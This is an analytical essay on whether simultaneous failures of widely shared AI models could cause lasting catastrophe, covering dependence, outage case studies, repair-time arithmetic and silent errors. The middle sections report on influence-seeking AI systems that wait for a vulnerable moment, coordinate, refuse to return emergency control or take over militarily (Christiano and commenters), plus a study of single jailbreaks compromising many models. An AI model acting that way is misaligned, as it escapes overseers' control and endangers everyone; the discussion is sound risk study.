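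Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to order drugs. The orders are more accurate, so the hospital can keep two days' stock instead of ten and spend the savings on patients. Other hospitals do the same. The staff who knew how to order by hand retire, and nobody maintains the old software. After ten years, the hospital can't go back to its old system, which needed larger stocks, trained staff and a supplier that took orders by phone. Each decision was sensible, and no manager had much reason to pay for protection against a general breakdown, since most of the benefit would have gone to others. Kleinberg and Raghavan's firms faced a similar problem, because each did best by using a shared hiring algorithm even though this made them worse off collectively.

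*Slopworld 2035*, a story on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the idea of careless dependence much further. In it, AI that is less capable than people destroys humanity through hype, overconfidence, greed and anti-intellectualism. The story illustrates how people can depend heavily on a machine that isn't very good.

The obvious objection to Manheim is that progress has so far made people safer. Rich countries lose far fewer lives to droughts and earthquakes than poor ones, partly because they can build well, import food and move people quickly. Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that droughts and earthquakes leave most of the world's systems working, while the hypothesis is about the failure of the systems themselves. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a society could become more fragile while looking safer every year until the large failure. Some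 of the things that affect fragility can still be measured, such as how many days' stock hospitals hold and how many of their staff can work without the model.

### The "Great Agentic Cascade of July 2028"

In *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, the journalist Gideon Lichfield (2025) imagines how such a failure might begin. Lichfield wrote the article for Bloomberg, which published it on 24 November 2025, according to Schneier on Security's *News in the Category "Rewiring Democracy"*. It also appears on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier. Lichfield modelled the opening on the internet outages of the preceding weeks.

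In the story, a minor bug stops a company that manages traffic for many of the world's largest internet services. The services' AI agents automatically start up servers at other cloud companies. Agents at those companies interpret the rush as a possible cyberattack, so they refuse new customers and slow service for existing ones. Some businesses switch to their own servers, which raises demand for electricity, and agents at the power utilities respond with rolling blackouts. Millions of self-driving cars lose their connection and pull over, leaving ambulances and fire engines stuck in traffic. Meanwhile, retail investors' trading agents try to profit from the unusual price movements and send the markets into chaos.

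Hundreds of people die, and share prices fall by trillions of dollars. After several days, a temporary closure of all markets and an enormous effort by IT staff restore some order. The death toll is far below the 10,000 that Bostrom and Cirkovic thought too few for a global catastrophe. The financial figure seems closer to their threshold, but a fall in share prices doesn't destroy factories or harvests, and prices can recover. The failures in the story therefore cascade without causing a lasting catastrophe.

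The story also differs from the failure of a single model. Lichfield's agents are of many different kinds, and each does what its owners intended, but the way they respond to one another causes harm. Much of the damage spreads through fallbacks, because the agents that look for replacement servers are supposed to keep their companies running. This possibility is a problem for anyone who counts on substitutes to limit the harm.

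Lichfield admits that experts could quibble with the details, and some links do look weak. For instance, a company that moves its work to its own servers also stops using someone else's, so total electricity demand might not rise much. His evidence on agents comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report. Many of the dangers he takes from it, such as agents deceiving their users or entering arms races, involve more than the accidental breakdown of a model without goals.

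Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that AI trading agents could cause a market meltdown by all responding to the same signal in the same way at the same moment, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). If thousands of firms used one model, they would be more likely to react alike, even if no individual decision was irrational.

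### From a failed model to a lasting catastrophe, step by step

The pessimistic case would be stronger if it required only one shared fault, with no attackers and no AI with aims. Paul Christiano's "correlated automation failure" also begins with a shock to a heavily automated society, but his automated systems seek influence. Suppose instead that a model that doesn't seek influence handles much of the ordering, scheduling and forecasting in several essential industries, and that most of the people who used to do this work have left.

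1. The shared model fails. A flaw from its training makes its answers unusable, and the two previous versions turn out to have the same flaw, so a rollback doesn't help. A bad update has disabled millions of machines before, as in the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024. A flaw that ruins every copy of a model and also survives a rollback is conjecture.

2. Hospitals, pharmacies, freight companies and grid operators lose the model together. The CrowdStrike failure is a partial precedent, since it hit several industries on the same day. No AI failure has yet disabled all four of these industries at once.

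3. The fallbacks overload. Suppose the failed model handled 40% of all AI work, while three rivals handled 20% each and could each take on a quarter more than usual. Together they could absorb 15 percentage points of the missing 40, which leaves more than 60% of the displaced work undone. Sudden surges have a precedent in the Cloudflare outage, when the rush to log in again delayed full recovery. A worldwide shortage of substitute models would be new.

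4. The tools for finding the fault are down. The provider's engineers have been using the model to read error logs and write repairs, so they now face a circular dependency, in which they need the failed system in order to fix it. Cloudflare's customers had a milder version of this problem when the outage kept many of them out of the control panel. It is conjecture that such a dependency could delay the repair of a major AI model for weeks.

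5. The failures begin to cause one another. Without good forecasts, grid operators cut power to some areas as a precaution. Freight depots there can't load medicines, and some of the data centres running the substitute models have to reduce their work. Failures have spread like this within a single industry. In August 2003, a fault in the alarm software at an Ohio power company helped a local problem grow into a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A worldwide loop between power, freight and AI is conjecture.

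6. Stocks run out before the repair is finished. The critical comparison is between buffer time (how long a service can keep people safe on stocks, reserves and improvised work) and repair time (how long it takes to restore the model or put a working fallback in its place). If hospitals have five days' supply of a drug and the repair takes fourteen, patients go without for nine days. If doctors can ration the drug to half its normal use, the supply lasts ten days and the gap shrinks to four. Shortages of medicine are common, but a worldwide shortage caused by a failed AI model has never happened.

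7. The harm outlasts the repair. People hoard food, essential workers stay at home to protect their families, and some governments lose control. When the model returns, many of the organisations that used it no longer function. There are precedents for social breakdown within a country, usually after a war or a long economic crisis. There is none for a worldwide breakdown that begins with failed software, so this is the most speculative step.

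Step 6 could cause many deaths, or even a global catastrophe, without causing a lasting one. The Spanish flu, for example, left farms, schools and governments in place. For the harm to last, something must prevent the survivors from rebuilding, such as the loss of skills, institutions or public order. Manheim's argument provides one reason why people might be unable to return to older methods. However, they would not have to rebuild everything the model used to run, only find a way of working that was good enough to feed people and treat the sick, and they would have strong reasons to look for one.

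The probability of the whole scenario is hard to estimate, and the disagreement is largely over how likely each step is to follow the one before. Suppose the first step has happened and each of the other six has a 50% chance of following. The chance of a lasting catastrophe is then 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. If such a failure occurred once a decade, the chance of a lasting catastrophe within fifty years would be nearly 8%, assuming nobody learned from the earlier failures. If each step instead had a 10% chance, a single failure would have a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a lasting catastrophe.

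Both sets of numbers are invented, and other routes to the same outcome could raise the total. But the assumption that nobody learns is implausible for a failure that reached even the third step, since it would be major news worldwide. It would give hospitals a strong reason to rebuild their stocks and governments a strong reason to require backups. The pessimistic case is therefore strongest if the first large failure is also the worst, or if the smaller failures before it end so quickly that organisations see no need to change.

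## The case that catastrophe would need a second cause

A broken model with no goals usually becomes less dangerous with time, because engineers learn more about the fault and users find other ways to work. On this third view, a simultaneous failure could still do lasting damage, but only if something else stopped people from repairing the model or managing without it. That might be other AI systems that do have goals, an unrelated disaster at the same time, or an attacker.

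Of the three possible second causes, only the disaster would make the catastrophe entirely accidental. The other two still matter because, if they account for most of the danger, preventing accidents would leave most of it in place.

### AI systems that seek influence

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano tells the best-known story in which a mass failure of automation is permanent, in *What failure looks like* (2019). Developers train AI by trying a huge number of patterns of behaviour and keeping those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own sake would also score well, because good work would earn it more responsibility. At first such systems would be useful and look harmless. Occasionally one would misbehave, for example when an automated company ran off with the money, and people would deal with it.

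Meanwhile, society would come to depend so heavily on automation that it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together. The influence-seeking systems would then have more to gain from a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate.

Christiano expects the catastrophe to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a local shock causes a few AI systems to fail. Their failure makes the disturbance larger, so other systems face conditions unlike any in their training and fail too. Frightened people then make things worse. He finds it hard to see how people could withstand this without a large and possibly very expensive effort to reduce their dependence on AI systems.

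Much of this could happen with a model that has no goals. A society can depend too heavily on such models, and unfamiliar conditions can make them fail one after another. But the scenario relies on the model having goals to explain why the failure comes at a vulnerable moment. Suppose the world is vulnerable 2% of the time. A random fault has a 2% chance of occurring then, while a system that waits for such a moment will always act during one, which makes it fifty times as dangerous.

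Christiano's story also depends on the AI systems' goals to explain why the catastrophe would be permanent. He thinks it differs from an ordinary accident mainly because powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards, and people probably can't get rid of them. That reason doesn't apply to a model that is merely broken, because it isn't trying to stay in charge.

A single scenario could also involve both kinds of system. A widely used goal-less model might break down by accident, and governments might give emergency control of freight and policing to other AI systems that still worked. If those systems sought influence, they might not give control back. Bales's assumption that no AI agents are insatiable would rule out the most extreme version of this. Christiano thinks influence-seeking could well arise by default, but he says he doesn't know how common it would be. In a later comment,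 he says his median outcome is that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Whether the systems would have to coordinate

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, raised two objections in the comments on Christiano's post. He argued that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. He also argued that a disaster isn't likely just because we couldn't recover from it. For example, he said we may already be unable to recover if every world leader staged a coup at once, but simultaneous coups aren't likely unless the leaders have strong ways to coordinate and to enforce a bargain afterwards.

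Wei Dai, a computer scientist, replied that such failures can happen without close coordination. In China's warlord era, in the early twentieth century, many military commanders became independent rulers around the same time. He thinks today's leaders hold back because most of them can't see what a coup would give them that they don't already have. AI systems might reason differently if they expected people to take back their influence, or if they could seize resources in the confusion.

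Ngo answered that it depends largely on how powerful each system is. He thought coordinating against the opposition of other systems would be difficult if each had about as much power as a company, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Copies of a single model might find it easier still, since each could predict what the others would do. But two identical systems that are each trying to make money for their own owner still have a reason to compete. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that coordination may become easier because OpenAI trains its models to work in teams, which may also lead them to coordinate in ways nobody has approved.

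Ngo's points about coordination and incentives don't apply if the shared cause is a software fault, so Wei Dai's reply to them is unnecessary in that case. Faulty copies can fail together without coordinating because they all carry the same flaw or received the same update. Incentives aren't needed either, since the computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike failure had none.

Ngo's more general point, that a failure we couldn't recover from may be very rare, still holds. But that rarity would depend on one developer's tests catching every serious fault. This is a much weaker protection than the one against a worldwide wave of coups, which would require nearly two hundred separate decisions to go the same way.

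The warlord example is more useful as a guide to what might happen after a failure. The commanders went on fighting for years because each wanted to keep or extend what he had taken. A faulty model has no such motive, but if a long failure left a government unable to pay its soldiers or feed its cities, some local commanders might well take over, and their ambition would then be the second cause.

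Ngo later reread the post and lowered his confidence in the scenario, finding it too vague to distinguish shocks that people could recover from and shocks they couldn't. He asked whether AI would have to control armies or whether controlling basic infrastructure would be enough. Carl Shulman, another commenter, had argued that AI systems in such a story would end up controlling military force, and Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of it. Military control helps to explain why people couldn't recover from a takeover by influence-seeking systems, but it doesn't explain why they couldn't recover from an accident. For a model without goals to cause lasting harm, something else must stop people from recovering, most obviously a disaster already under way.

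### A war, pandemic or natural disaster at the same time

A similar problem arises with climate engineering. GCRI, a research institute that studies global catastrophic risks, describes a scenario in which people cool the planet by altering the upper atmosphere until a war or an epidemic stops them. Temperatures then rise rapidly, harming a population that the war or epidemic has already weakened. Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide* explains that the danger depends on how likely the other catastrophe is, how it would affect people's ability to continue the engineering, and how well they could endure the warming.

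The same questions apply to an AI model that a society can hardly do without. The comparison isn't exact, because climate engineering hides warming that returns as soon as the engineering stops. When a model stops, people lose its help but don't face a similar built-up hazard.

The chance of an overlap depends partly on repair time. Suppose that serious shocks begin at random, s times a year on average, and that the worst of each lasts D days. A model fails and takes R days to repair. The two events overlap if the shock begins at any point from D days before the failure to R days after it, a window of R + D days. As long as the chance is small, it is roughly

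s × (R + D) / 365

Essential services may be able to cope with both problems at once for b days, in which case only a longer overlap would do much harm. The window then shrinks to R + D − 2b days, if the shock and the repair each last longer than b days. The table assumes one shock every twenty years (s = 0.05), a worst phase of 60 days, and services that can cope for five days (b = 5).

| Repair time | Chance of any overlap | Chance of an overlap longer than five days |
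|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.8% | 0 |
| 14 days | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 90 days | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| 365 days | 5.8% | 5.7% |

These are the chances for a single failure. If such a failure happened once a decade, the chance of at least one long overlap in fifty years would be about 4% with a 14-day repair and 9% with a 90-day repair. The inputs are invented, and an overlap is not yet a catastrophe. Still, the calculation shows that a repair faster than the buffer time removes the chance of a long overlap, while cutting a repair from three months to two weeks only about halves it.

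The view that catastrophe needs a second cause is less reassuring than it sounds, because some shocks last so long that a faster repair barely reduces the chance of an AI failure overlapping with one. Suppose a shock that lasts two years, such as the worst of a pandemic, begins every twenty years. The world then spends about a tenth of its time in one, so the chance of some overlap is about 10% whether the repair takes a day or a fortnight. A faster repair still helps, but mostly by shortening the time that people have to deal with both problems.

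The formula also assumes that the two events are independent, and often they wouldn't be. A war could cut the cables or power lines that a provider's servers depend on. It could also lead to a forced withdrawal, like that of Claude Fable 5. An epidemic might keep repair engineers at home. It could also produce patterns of illness and shopping that were absent from the model's training data, so that every copy misread them in the same way.

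If failures normally happen once a decade, the chance that one begins during a particular 60-day shock is about 1.6%. That chance would rise to about 15% if the strain of the shock made failures ten times as frequent.

The failure might also cause the shock. When one of Cloudflare's own files caused an outage, its engineers at first suspected an attack. A government that suddenly lost a model used across its banks and ministries could make the same mistake during a tense week and retaliate against a country that had not attacked it. But a crisis might also bring fewer bad software updates than usual, because companies often postpone updates when a breakdown would be especially damaging.

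When two events combine, it can be hard to say which of them caused the catastrophe. For example, a pandemic might kill 6 million people by itself, and a model failure might kill 10,000. If the failure came at the peak of the pandemic and hospitals couldn't manage their supplies, the two together might kill 12 million. That would pass the 10 million mark for a global catastrophe, which neither event would have reached alone. Defenders of the second-cause view can say that the failure needed the pandemic to become a catastrophe. Their opponents can say that about 6 million people would have lived if the model had kept working. Both are right, and preventing either event would save at least 6 million lives.

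### An attacker who exploits a shared weakness

An attacker can deliberately make many models fail together, but only if the models share a weakness. Standard tests measure how often attacks succeed against one model, or how often an attack on one model also works on another. They don't measure how few attacks would be enough to compromise a whole group of models.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure of this. Their score is the smallest number of attacks that together compromise at least a chosen share of the group, such as 85% or all of it, divided by the number of models. In a group of eight, the score is 1/8 if a single attack works on every model, and 1 if each model requires its own attack. A low score indicates a "vulnerability monoculture". Finding the smallest number exactly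 is usually impractical, so they search for an attack that works on as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeat with the rest. This can miss better combinations, so the true score may be lower than the estimate.

They used the measure to study distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. They tested language models in their original form, then after training on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and again after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average number of attacks needed to compromise every model in a group.

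| Group | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1 and Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them from one family | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Testing each model separately could miss much of this change. In a third group, of ten small models, the score for compromising 85% of the group fell by 15% after training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, while the models' average individual robustness fell by only 5.3%. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found a clearer case in programs that recognise handwritten digits. Training them all on one teacher's answers reduced the number of attacks required without noticeably changing how easy each one was to attack.

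An organisation that pays for a second model as a fallback may therefore have less protection against an attacker than it thinks, even if the two models come from different companies. It is hard to say how much less, because the language models in these tests were small and medium-sized open ones, and the researchers had full access to them. An attack also counted as a success if the model gave a harmful answer to a request it should have refused, which is very different from disabling a hospital's ordering system.

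The same weakness would also be much less dangerous without an attacker. Suppose one request in a trillion triggers it by chance, and the models together handle a billion requests a day. It would appear about once every three years, in a single conversation. An attacker who knew about it could trigger it in thousands of places within an hour.

Attackers can also choose when to act, as the influence-seeking systems do in Christiano's story. A state at war might wait until an accident had taken down its enemy's main model and then attack the substitutes, which could share a weakness if their developers had used the same teacher model. A fallback that had worked in every earlier outage might then fail within hours of the model it replaced.

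## How much would fail at the same time

When a shared model fails, the harm depends less on how many organisations use it than on how much of their work stops without it. That amount is hard to measure because a provider can count the requests its model answers but usually doesn't know what depends on the answers. Hospitals know which of their own tasks depend on the model, but none of them knows how many others would be looking for a substitute at the same time.

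### Office work and work that stops

Two hypothetical hospitals might both report in a survey that they use AI. One uses a model to draft letters to family doctors, while the other uses the same model to order drugs and has no other ordering system. If the model fails for a day, the first hospital sends its letters late and the second starts to run down its drug stocks. Other essential services could use a model in either of these ways.

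| Service | Office work, which can wait | Operations that stop without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Drafting letters to family doctors | Ordering drugs |
| Emergency dispatch | Summarising last week's calls | Choosing which ambulance to send |
| Power and water | Writing maintenance reports | Adjusting pumps or matching supply to demand |
| Payments | Answering customers' questions | Approving each card payment |
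| Government | Preparing briefing papers | Calculating and paying benefits |

Office work can also become urgent if the failure lasts. Late letters do little harm for a week, but after a month many family doctors won't know which drugs their patients are taking.

Surveys of AI use and figures for total use are therefore poor guides to how much people depend on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give a figure for generative AI of at most 3.5% of US work hours in August 2024. That figure is now old, and even a small share of hours could include a step that everything else has to wait for. The CrowdStrike update crashed less than 1% of Windows computers, yet researchers found disruptions at about a third of the US hospitals they checked.

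During an outage, AI companies' status pages list which products and models have errors and when they recovered, but not which hospitals, dispatch centres or water companies use them. A better measure would be the share of hospitals that would have to cancel treatment within a day, or a week, of losing a particular model.

One concrete figure for government comes from the US defence department. Early in 2026, after a dispute over military use of Anthropic's Claude models, President Trump told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. In mid-June, about three months after the department says it expelled Anthropic, it announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models, Fortune (2026) reported. It also promised to "no longer be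 single-threaded to one AI provider".

Read literally, this means at least two-thirds of the department's AI workflows had run on models from one company, Anthropic. It could also refer only to the workflows that used Anthropic's models, in which case up to a third of them had still not moved after three months. Either reading suggests heavy dependence. But a count of workflows treats drafting a memo the same as planning an operation, and a department in a public feud with its supplier had a strong incentive to make the change sound quick and complete.

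### Why work gathers on a few models

The economics of AI encourage this kind of dependence. Vipra and Korinek (2023) write in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that a leading model costs a great deal to train but very little to run for one more customer. If two providers each spend $1 billion on training, one that answers 100 billion requests has to recover one cent on each, while one that answers 10 billion has to recover ten cents. The larger provider can therefore charge less and attract still more customers.

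Vipra and Korinek expected one or a few producers to dominate the market for the most capable models, with strong competition among weaker models. They warned of systemic risk if organisations throughout the economy used the same one or few models. They also thought having few producers might have a benefit, because a developer with fewer rivals would feel less pressure to rush out products and neglect safety.

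The market so far has a few leading producers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a hospital can find a second supplier. However, models from competing companies may run on the same equipment.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok began to fail within an hour and a half of one another (some reports still call SpaceXAI by the name xAI).

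| Pacific Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6:23 a.m. | Anthropic reports errors on several Claude models |
| 6:30 | Grok's outage begins |
| 6:41 | Anthropic says it has identified the cause of its errors |
| 7:43 | A routing error starts to keep some users out of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool |
| 8:17 | OpenAI fixes the routing error, but a second period of errors follows |
| 8:25 | Only two Claude models still have problems |
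| 9:16 | Claude recovers |
| 9:55 | OpenAI marks its incident as resolved |
| About 10:00 | Grok recovers |

ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives the start and end times for Claude, and IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status updates, gives the steps between them. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the times of the routing error. ITPro puts OpenAI's recovery at 9:15, but Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's updates, puts it at 9:55.

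SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). The company did not name the partners or explain what had gone wrong at the centre.

Anthropic is an obvious candidate. In May it had agreed to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, one of SpaceX's data centres in Memphis, ITPro reported. SpaceX's filing for its share sale, quoted in Willison (2026), shows the deal also covered capacity at a second site, Colossus II. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

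Several details fit the idea that the Memphis failure also hit Claude. Claude and Grok began to fail within minutes of each other, and Anthropic attributed its outage to an unspecified "infrastructure issue". Five or more Claude models had errors at once, which suggests a problem with servers or networks rather than a flaw in one model's weights. According to IsDown's machine-written summary, users saw "Overloaded" errors, as one would expect if Anthropic had lost some of its servers and the rest had to handle all the requests. Anthropic said it had identified the cause within about 15 minutes of its first update, but it took over two hours more to deploy a fix, perhaps because it was waiting for someone else to make a repair.

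None of this proves that the outages were linked. Claude recovered about 45 minutes before Grok, which could mean that Anthropic had moved its work to other suppliers' servers, or that the two failures had different causes. It's unclear whether the two models shared a building. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 because it had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when connecting it to its other data centres. If Grok no longer ran there, a fault in Colossus 1 alone would not explain both outages. The fault would have to be at Colossus II, or in something the sites share, such as a power supply or a network connection.

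OpenAI's outage is even harder to connect to Memphis. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime in their clouds that day, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were working normally, which rules out the most obvious shared suppliers. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the overlap was a coincidence or came from an unnoticed dependency. The next day, none of the three AI companies had published a detailed explanation, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

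OpenAI did publish an explanation of an earlier outage, which began with a supplier. On 23 July 2026, ChatGPT and other services had errors for nearly seven hours because maintenance went wrong on an infrastructure provider's network, OpenAI (2026) reported. Service had begun to recover when the provider's automatic protection against flooding attacks disrupted the network again. If that provider had also carried traffic for one of OpenAI's rivals, both companies' services could have failed for the same reason, even if they shared no code.

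Whatever caused the failures on 3 September, a firm that used Claude and kept Grok as its fallback would have lost both for most of the morning. International Business Times reports that Cursor, a coding tool that draws on models from several developers, blamed its own problems that day on the failures of Grok and Claude.

Anthropic's reliance on SpaceXAI is also set to grow. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceXAI's capacity. It expects all of that capacity to be available in December 2026, when it would pay about $3.1 billion a month. By comparison, its agreement with Amazon commits it to at least $110 billion over ten years, an average of roughly $0.9 billion a month. If much of the new SpaceXAI capacity is in Memphis, a failure there in 2027 could disable a larger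 part of Claude than one in September 2026.

### Where the displaced users go

Some users of the social network X suggested that people who couldn't reach Claude or Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of events is consistent with this, since ChatGPT's problems began 80 minutes after Claude's.

OpenAI blamed a routing error, meaning that requests were going to the wrong place, which can happen with ordinary traffic. It also fixed the error at 8:17, when Claude and Grok were both still failing and displaced users were presumably still arriving. Both points count against the theory. The theory could more easily explain the second period of errors, because OpenAI said only that it had taken "mitigation measures". A graph of requests to ChatGPT that morning would probably settle the question.

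Google's Gemini had a smaller problem that might be related. International Business Times reports trouble with newly created API keys, the credentials that outside software needs to use a model. A developer leaving another provider in a hurry would need a new key, but Google did not link the trouble to developers switching providers.

Even if the theory is wrong about 3 September, a large enough failure could overload the substitutes. Suppose total demand is 100 units. One provider carries 40 and fails, and the others carry 60 and have 20% to spare. They can absorb 12 units, which leaves 28 unserved. In general, if the failed provider carried a share *f* of demand and the others have spare capacity equal to a fraction *s* of their normal work, the share that goes unserved is

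*f* − *s*(1 − *f*)

or zero if the result is negative. To cover the whole loss, the others need *s* to be at least *f*/(1 − *f*).

| Failed provider's share | Unserved if the others have 20% to spare | Spare capacity needed to cover everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 11% |
| 25% | 10% | 33% |
| 40% | 28% | 67% |
| 60% | 52% | 150% |

The last column rises steeply because a larger failure leaves more work to cover and fewer companies to cover it. Few companies would pay for that many idle servers in case a competitor's service failed. If another provider with 20 units had also failed, the remaining providers, which normally handle 40 units, would have had spare capacity for only 8 more, and 52 units would have gone unserved.

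The harm also depends on whose requests fail. In the original example, 100 units of demand arrive at servers that can handle 72. If the servers accept requests at random, every customer loses 28% of its requests, including hospitals that never used the failed provider. Programs often resend refused requests, and if each refused request were sent again once, the servers would receive 128 units of requests with capacity for the same 72. If essential services account for 5 of the original 100 units, a rule that gave them priority would protect all 5 without extra servers. Such a rule could help patients more than a large increase in spare capacity.

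The example treats the failure as total, but real failures are often partial. If the provider with 40 units lost only a quarter of its requests, the other providers could take on all 10 units. On the other hand, the example assumes that any model can immediately do another's work. Many customers would first have to adapt their software, and a second model might not help with a silent error, since models from different developers can make the same mistakes.

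### How often AI services fail

Ookla, which owns the outage-reporting site Downdetector, used reports from US users between January 2025 and April 2026 to count major disruption days for AI services. It defined these as days on which a service drew more than ten times its normal daily number of reports. For the leading AI platforms, the count rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026).

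The 51-day total adds up separate counts for each service: 39 for Claude, 7 for Gemini, 3 for Microsoft's Copilot and 2 for ChatGPT. Two services that failed on the same date would add two days. The total therefore does not mean that AI was unavailable for more than half the quarter. Because more than three-quarters of the total comes from Claude, the figures support a claim about Claude much better than a claim about AI services in general.

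The definition also makes services hard to compare. A service that normally gets 50 reports a day passes the threshold at 501, while one that normally gets 5,000 needs more than 50,000. If Ookla calculated the normal level from a period when a service had far fewer users, growth would produce more disruption days even if reliability stayed the same.

User reports have other limits, as the September outages showed. Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT that day, its highest total for a ChatGPT outage in over a year. On Pulsetic, which rated the same incident "minor", reports peaked at 11 an hour. Downdetector also recorded a jump in complaints about Gemini, although Google never confirmed a full outage. Some of the people who complained about Gemini may have had trouble with another service, or with a product that used several models.

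For essential services, the more serious problem is that Downdetector relies on reports from people, so a day with few reports could be much more dangerous than a day with 340,000. A student who can't reach a chatbot may complain within a minute, but a program that orders drugs for a hospital won't file a report. A silent error also produces no complaints until someone notices the wrong answers.

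Ookla's counts help in judging whether the overlap on 3 September could have been chance. In the first quarter of 2026, Claude had a disruption on 39 of 90 days and ChatGPT on 2. If the two were independent, we would expect both to have a disruption on the same day about 0.9 times a quarter (90 × (39/90) × (2/90)). If disruptions start at random within a ten-hour working day, two on the same date will start within 80 minutes of each other about a quarter of the time. Claude and ChatGPT would then fail almost together by chance a little less than once a year.

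That makes coincidence a reasonable explanation for ChatGPT's part in the outages, if the rates were similar in September. It is less convincing for Claude and Grok, which failed within minutes of each other and whose owners had a contract for computing capacity in the same city.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn in June 2026 because of a US export-control order that also covered the closely related Mythos 5. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic received the order on 12 June as a private letter from the Commerce Department. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) says that a "trusted partner", which CNN identified as Amazon, had found the jailbreak that worried the government. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was.

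The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. To comply, Anthropic carried out a general shutdown, which the order did not require (CADE, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, 2026). Customers who bought the model through Amazon's cloud lost access along with those who used Anthropic's website, so a second seller of the same model was no protection. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

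Fortune (2026) reported that customers still had Claude Opus 4.8. It was an unusually convenient fallback because it was already running as part of the product. Anthropic's chatbot had been passing it the questions about biology and cybersecurity that Fable 5 declined. Some customers may still have preferred to use a rival's model or wait.

If organisations moved 2% of their work to a new model each month, 0.2% would have moved after three days, which is how long Fable 5 had been on sale, and 72% after three years. The same order could be a nuisance after three days and a disaster after three years. The defence department's break with Anthropic is a better test because the department had relied on the models for longer. After three months, it still described its move away from them as partly done.

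The suspension is better evidence of who would get a withdrawn model back first. On 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls, the government let a select group of US companies and government agencies use Mythos 5. A government could likewise restore a model to hospitals and power companies first, if it knew which of them depended on it. Hospitals abroad might have to wait longer.

A government can also restrict several developers at once. That same month, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved partners. The request delayed a launch, so nobody lost a model they were already using. But a European hospital with contracts with both Anthropic and OpenAI would still depend on the US government's decisions. It could reduce that risk by keeping an open-weight model on its own computers, where a government couldn't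 easily switch it off.

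## Whether people would notice the fault and could work without the model

Hospital staff notice an outage within minutes, but a silent error can go on for weeks. The harm it does depends on how soon somebody notices it and whether staff can still do the work after switching the model off.

### How silent errors add up

The harm from a silent error is roughly

harm = cases per day × added error rate × days until detection

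The added error rate counts only the errors that the model wasn't making before the fault. Suppose clinicians use one model for a million cases a day, and an update adds half a percentage point to its error rate. If nobody notices for 30 days, the fault causes

1,000,000 × 0.005 × 30 = 150,000 extra errors

A quick repair helps little if the fault goes unnoticed for weeks. If a faulty update caused 5,000 errors a day, for example, restoring the old version in an hour instead of a day would prevent fewer than 5,000 errors, while noticing the fault after three days instead of 30 would prevent 135,000.

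Most errors don't injure anyone. If one in ten did, the fault would harm 15,000 patients. A one-day outage that delayed a million patients would have to harm 1.5% of them to do as much damage. An outage in ambulance dispatch might well do that, but an outage in a tool that summarises letters almost certainly wouldn't, because staff would know to read the letters themselves.

Reviewers also have to find the 150,000 faulty cases afterwards, among 30 million that look much the same. At ten minutes a case, a thousand reviewers would need nearly three years to check them all.

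### Which errors come to light

Some errors have quick and visible consequences. A delivery turns up at the wrong ward, or a pharmacist sees a dose ten times too high and phones the doctor. Other errors look like correct answers. A patient with a missed tumour gets the same all-clear as a healthy one, and may feel fine for a year. To find such an error, someone has to compare the model's answer with an independent source, such as a biopsy, the original letter or a second reader.

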